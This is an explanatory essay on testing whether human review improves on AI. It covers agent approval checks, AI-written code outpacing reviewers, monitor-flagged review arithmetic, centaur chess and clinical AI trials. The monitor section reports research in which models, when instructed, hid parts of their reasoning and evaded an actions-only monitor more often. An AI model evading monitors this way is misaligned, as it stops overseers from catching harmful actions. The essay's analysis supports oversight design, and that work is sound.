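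In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the automatic check missed 17%. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The user has unique human knowledge of what they meant, so a short question is worth the interruption.

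People also seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. But many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety, and the raters studied by Shi and colleagues approved more dangerous plans when they had AI help. Plan review therefore needs to be tested separately. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the automatic check approve his own coding work, but when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, he checks each review himself. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

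### When AI produces more than people can review

An organisation can also let the agent work undisturbed and then review the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, the developers had roughly reached that goal, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

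The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

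| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so reviewers did not become lazier, but they approved the additional pull requests without comment. Meanwhile, the number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold. AI reviewers filled the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

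He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and pull requests labelled as AI-written were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear, because these measures miss security holes and hard-to-maintain code. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may see different effects.

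Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share reviewed fell below 30%, but it was only about half even before agents were common.

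### Reviewing everything or only what a monitor flags

If people can't review everything well, an organisation can use software to choose what they see. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how a monitor can trigger a human review when it detects worrying behaviour by an AI agent.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, of which 5 are harmful. A person who reviews all 1,000 gets tired and catches half of the harmful ones, so 2.5 get through on average. Now suppose a monitor flags 50 actions, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, and the person reviews only those. They have almost ten minutes for each and catch 90% of the 4 harmful ones, or 3.6. The other 0.4 get through, along with the one the monitor missed, for a total of 1.4.

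More generally, reviewing only flagged actions lets less harm through if

share of harmful actions flagged × share of those that the person catches > share that the person would catch by reviewing everything.

Here 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5. Several changes would reverse the result:

- **The person is good at reviewing everything.** Someone who caught more than 72% of harmful actions in a full review should do the full review. This is plausible for 20 actions a day, but not for 1,000.
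- **The monitor misses more.** If it flagged less than 56% of the harmful actions, the full review would be better.
- **The person relies on the monitor too much or too little.** If they caught less than 63% of the flagged harmful actions, the full review would be better. This could happen if the monitor raised so many false alarms that people began to dismiss them.
- **The missed action is much worse than the others.** If the unflagged action would do more than 3.2 times as much damage as each of the other four, the full review would prevent more damage, even though it lets more harmful actions through.

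The organisation could also block every flagged action automatically. Only the one unflagged harmful action would then get through, instead of 1.4, but the agent would lose 46 harmless actions. When a person reviews the flagged actions, their job is therefore mainly to release false alarms, but they also release 0.4 harmful actions by mistake. Automatic blocking may be the better choice where the agent can easily find another way to do its task, as Anthropic reports Claude Code usually does.

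The monitor's share is the least secure number in this calculation. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, are better at leaving things out of that reasoning when told to, and in one test evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. The researchers had instructed the models to do these things, so the results don't show how often models do them in ordinary use.

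An organisation can't use the flagged actions alone to work out what share of harmful actions its monitor catches, because they don't include the ones it missed. Checking a random 50 of the 950 unflagged actions would have only about a 5% chance of including the harmful one. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with its participants, is more efficient. If the monitor flagged 32 of 40 imitations, it would probably catch between about 65% and 90% of actions of that kind. In this example, that is enough to favour reviewing only what it flags. The imitations have to resemble the harm the organisation fears, including the kinds an agent might try to hide.

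## Testing again as the AI improves

A test of a person and an AI together applies only to the version of the AI tested. When the AI improves, the person's part in the decision can go from helping to doing harm, even if nobody works any differently.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 70 of 100 scans and an AI on 68. Both are right on 58, only the radiologist on 12 and only the AI on 10. At the average rates used earlier (*k* = 0.80, *a* = 0.34), the two together are right on 71. The supplier then releases a version of the AI that is right on 85. Both are now right on 64, only the radiologist on 6 and only the AI on 21, and the two together are right on 76. Giving the radiologist the final say now produces nine fewer correct results than using the AI alone, whereas before the update it produced three more. The hospital will probably still call the update a success, because the pair's score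 has risen.

An update to the AI can lower the team's score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cites 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI could make the team less accurate because people relied on it too much.

### Two thresholds of AI ability

The same paper explains such reversals with a mathematical model. In the model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown number, such as the size of a tumour, using clues from a common pool. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It is high if both use the same X-ray, and lower if the AI also uses data from thousands of patients that the radiologist hasn't seen.

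People in the model treat shared information as if it were new, an error called *correlation neglect*. For example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and suspects a large tumour. The AI gives a high estimate because of the same shadow, but the radiologist takes this as independent confirmation and raises their own estimate too far.

Let *b* be what anyone would know before examining the patient, *r* the radiologist's information, *m* the AI's information and *v* the overlap. The first three are precisions, meaning 1 divided by the variance of the error. The average squared errors are:

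- radiologist alone: 1 / (*b* + *r*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*b* + *m*)
- radiologist with AI: 1 / (*b* + *r* + *m*) + 2*vm* / (*b* + *r* + *m*)²

The last fraction is the penalty for overlap. In the illustration below, a guess based only on typical tumours has an average squared error of 100 mm², the radiologist's own information is as informative as knowing what tumours are typical, and the overlap is 60%. Lower figures are better.

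| AI's information, relative to the radiologist's | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | Radiologist who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 50.0 | 83.3 | 50.4 | 49.2 |
| 0.8 times | 50.0 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 45.9 |
| 1.5 times | 50.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 39.7 |

The weak AI makes the radiologist slightly worse, the middling one produces synergy, and the strong one does better without the radiologist. Two thresholds separate these outcomes. The AI starts to help the radiologist when *m* is greater than (*b* + *r*)(2*v* − 1), and it does better alone than with the radiologist when 2*vm*(*b* + *m*) is greater than *r*(*b* + *r* + *m*). Synergy is possible only if the AI reaches the first threshold before the second. More overlap raises the first and lowers the second, so the range between them narrows:

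| Overlap | AI starts to help the radiologist at | AI alone becomes the best option at |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any level | 2.56 times the radiologist's information |
| 50% | any level | 1.41 times |
| 60% | 0.40 times | 1.21 times |
| 70% | 0.80 times | 1.06 times |
| 75% or more | no level at which the pair is best | 1.00 times |

The paper argues that overlap stays roughly constant while an AI improves by taking in more from the same sources. In that case, a hospital that keeps installing better versions moves down the rows of the first table. Overlap can change if the AI gets a new source. For example, if it starts reading patient histories that the radiologist already knows, it may become more accurate but give the radiologist less new information.

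In the model, AI alone eventually outperforms a person working with AI, but only because people keep double-counting information that they and the AI both have. A radiologist who allowed for this overlap would still do slightly better than the strong AI alone. The paper has no experimental data. It also assumes that people otherwise give the AI as much weight as it deserves, whereas real people often give it too little. The thresholds therefore show why a good arrangement can stop working, but a hospital can't use them to predict when its own will.

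### Chess since 1998

Chess has the longest record of people and computers deciding together. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, introduced "advanced chess" a year later in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov drew a match 3–3, each consulting a computer during their games. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), the hope was that the chess program, or engine, would calculate while the person planned.

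In 2005, a "freestyle" chess tournament let players use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. They beat teams that included grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above them. Two entries from Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

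People often cite this victory as proof that human-computer teams beat computers. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) says that such teams consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. But ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) describes the winner of the second tournament as a team "driven by the program Hydra", so the teams' advantage over computers was less secure than that claim suggests.

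The amateurs' success also shows that the useful skill had changed. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch studied 3,281 chess competitions, comparing the same players with and without engines, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. They found that skill at ordinary chess had little relation, or even a negative one, to skill at working with an engine. Choosing and configuring the engines mattered more.

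Chess engines kept improving, and in a 2017 freestyle tournament an engine playing alone came first while the best human-computer team came third. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes how a program has since taken over even the job of choosing between engines.

The human contribution has shrunk in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls beating a strong opponent with a rook move he had found by studying a published opening. Engines of the time preferred to castle, which won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, because they could not calculate far enough to see the difference. Edwards says this kind of research stopped winning games once engines used neural networks. He won the 32nd world championship, but The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence*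 (2022) points out that one of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error and the other against someone who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Of the championship's 120 games not decided in these ways, 119 were draws. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by 2025, about 98% of games in many tournaments were draws.

The draws show that players can rarely add enough to beat an opponent who also has a good engine. People may still add something, since perfect play by both sides may always lead to a draw.

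Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation suggests why. They paired Maia, a program trained to play chess like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. Playing alone against a third engine, Maia averaged 0.40 points per game and a Leela of similar strength averaged 0.35, with a win worth 1 point and a draw 0.5. The team averaged 0.48 to 0.50 with a chess engine as manager. It averaged 0.54 with a manager that was trained only to recognise which partner to trust and had no access to the suggested moves.

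When Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela somewhat stronger than Maia, the gains shrank, and when they made it much stronger, neither manager achieved synergy. A manager that could simulate how the game would continue against that exact opponent still did. Maia therefore still offered some better moves, but identifying them required foresight that is impossible in practice.

People probably no longer improve the best chess engines' choice of moves, though they may still help with long-term preparation. In 2018 the writer Gwern concluded much more broadly that no useful pairing of person and machine will last more than ten years, according to the summary in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). One commenter doubted that a game with limited options and full information supports such a general claim. The objection is fair because a chess engine has all the information about the position that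 the player has, whereas an AI may lack much of what a doctor knows about a patient.

### Doctors with chatbots

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The finding is now out of date, since the model is several generations old and the doctors had no training in using it.

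In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues changed how doctors and the AI worked together. The clinician and the AI each gave a diagnosis, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. This time doctors clearly benefited, but the AI alone still scored highest.

| Written cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
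| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Nori and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | not tested | 80% to 85.5% |

In the second row, the difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone could be due to chance. The third row comes from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Nori's team used 304 unusually difficult published cases, and the 21 doctors were generalists who could not search the web or consult colleagues. The gap they found therefore exaggerates the AI's lead over doctors in ordinary practice.

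Written cases also leave out the work of examining the patient and deciding what to record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) is a fairer test of practice, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study. No patients received care from the AI alone, so the study is evidence of augmentation but can't test for synergy.

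The Swedish mammography trial also didn't measure AI alone. ScreenTrustCAD did, on real patients, and found that one radiologist with AI detected slightly more cancers than AI alone. A radiologist may therefore still help in screening, at least with the AI used in that trial. AI now does better than doctors on written cases, but a hospital shouldn't remove its doctors on that evidence, because it would also lose the people who gather the facts.

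### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, the balance between person and AI can change during a single project. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had worked with the company's AI, Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

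The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. No person could have checked that many lines by hand. But checking the steps doesn't establish that the formal statement means the same as the Riemann hypothesis, so someone has to judge that separately.

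Alpöge's account fits the idea that a person can still help choose a direction after the AI has become better at the detailed work. But nobody ran the same project without him, so his account can't show how much his guidance added or whether Claude would have found the approach alone. A manager whose staff report something similar should test the early and late stages of the work separately, since a person may help in one and slow down the other.

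### Does the person's contribution move elsewhere?

Defenders of a lasting human role accept that AI will overtake people at many tasks, but expect people to contribute in other ways. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a person whose input on individual chess moves mostly adds errors may still help by setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that scientists remain better than AI at recognising important questions. Margondai and colleagues expect people to specify tasks, verify results and oversee systems.

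The evidence that people improve on AI is strongest when they have context the AI lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made fewer errors when they knew the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. But this advantage lasts only until the AI gets the same information. If a hospital can safely give the AI this history, it should then test whether the radiologist still improves the result.

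There is also some evidence for unfamiliar cases. In the inventory game, participants ordered more when deliveries vanished and the model failed to account for it. Margondai and colleagues also list tests of novel problems on which people did far better than AI, but these date from 2023 to 2025 and are a poor guide to current AI. In 2023, people scored 92% on one of these tests and GPT-4 scored 15%, but AI systems have since improved substantially.

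Choosing goals is harder to test, because there is often no correct answer. A hospital cannot measure how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. People should make that choice even if an AI reads every scan better than they do, but one choice can cover thousands of scans.

People moved to a higher-level role won't necessarily help there. In the inventory game, occasional written guidance from participants did not improve the model's score, and people approving Claude Code's commands stopped far fewer dangerous ones than the automatic check did. In chess, the person's new job was to choose the engine, but a program then took that over. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the shift they expect is visible in experiments but barely so in data on actual jobs. An organisation should therefore test the new role as carefully as it tested the old one.

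### When to test again, and on which cases

An organisation should test again before it adopts a new version of the AI. It should also test when the AI gains a new source of information, when the mix of cases or the staff changes, when people start overriding the AI much more or less often, and after any serious error. Some suppliers change their models without much notice, so the organisation should also test on a regular schedule. Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has overtaken experts, it often went from well below expert level to at least matching it in one to two years. A test every six months would catch such a change partway through.

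The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the new version in the background on current cases, without showing its answers to staff. This measures the AI alone.
2. Have staff judge a random sample of those cases unaided, and fill in the table of who was right.
3. Let a small group of staff use the new version's advice on further cases, and record their final decisions. People may respond differently to a new version, so old values of *k* and *a* are not enough.
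4. Compare the person, the AI and the pair, both overall and for each important type of case.

The test cases should be recent or private, because an AI may have been trained on published ones. The sample should also include cases on which the person and the AI agreed, because checking only their disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

Comparing the pair with the AI alone takes less work. The two differ only where a person overrode the AI, so for a yes-or-no decision the organisation needs to find the right answer only in those cases. In the running example, the radiologist overrides the AI on 14 scans in 100 and is right on 5 of those 14. Checking about 95 overrides, from some 680 scans, would give an 80% chance of detecting that the overrides do more harm than good.

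### Including rare cases

A random sample contains too few rare cases. If a dangerous condition appears in one scan in 500, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none. The hospital should collect a separate set of rare cases from its archive or from other hospitals, and add artificial cases for failures it has never seen, such as a scanner fault. Thirty cases are enough to reveal a large weakness, but an AI that gets all 30 right could still miss almost 10% of such cases.

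The hospital should score this set separately and weight it by how often the condition occurs and how much harm a miss does. Suppose the radiologist and AI together are right on 88% of ordinary scans and the AI alone on 92%, but on the rare condition the pair is right on 80% and the AI on only 40%. In 10,000 scans, 20 of them with the rare condition, keeping the radiologist on every case causes about 399 more ordinary errors and prevents 8 rare ones. This is worthwhile only if a rare error is more than about 50 times as harmful as an ordinary one. If software or a nurse can flag patients who may have the condition beforehand, the hospital can send only those patients to the radiologist, avoiding most of the extra ordinary errors while still preventing most of the 8 rare ones.

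### Narrowing, moving or ending the person's role

| Result of the test | What to do |
|---|---|
| The pair beats the AI alone by enough to justify the person's time | Keep the arrangement |
| Overrides help on some types of case and do harm on others | Narrow the role to the types where they help |
| Unaided people are right on many of the AI's errors, but the pair doesn't beat the AI | Move the role: collect people's judgements separately, or have them supply the missing context |
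| People correct too few of the AI's errors to help on any type of case, including rare ones | End case-by-case decisions, unless the person is there for a reason other than accuracy |

The organisation should decide what counts as "enough" before it sees the results. One poor result may be due to chance, so the organisation should confirm it on new cases before ending a person's role, unless that person is clearly causing serious harm. It can narrow a role sooner, because that is easier to reverse.

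After a hospital ends people's role in judging cases, it should still have them judge a small random sample without seeing the AI's answers. This can reveal whether the AI has begun to fail on a new kind of patient, and it keeps a few people in practice in case they need to take the work back.
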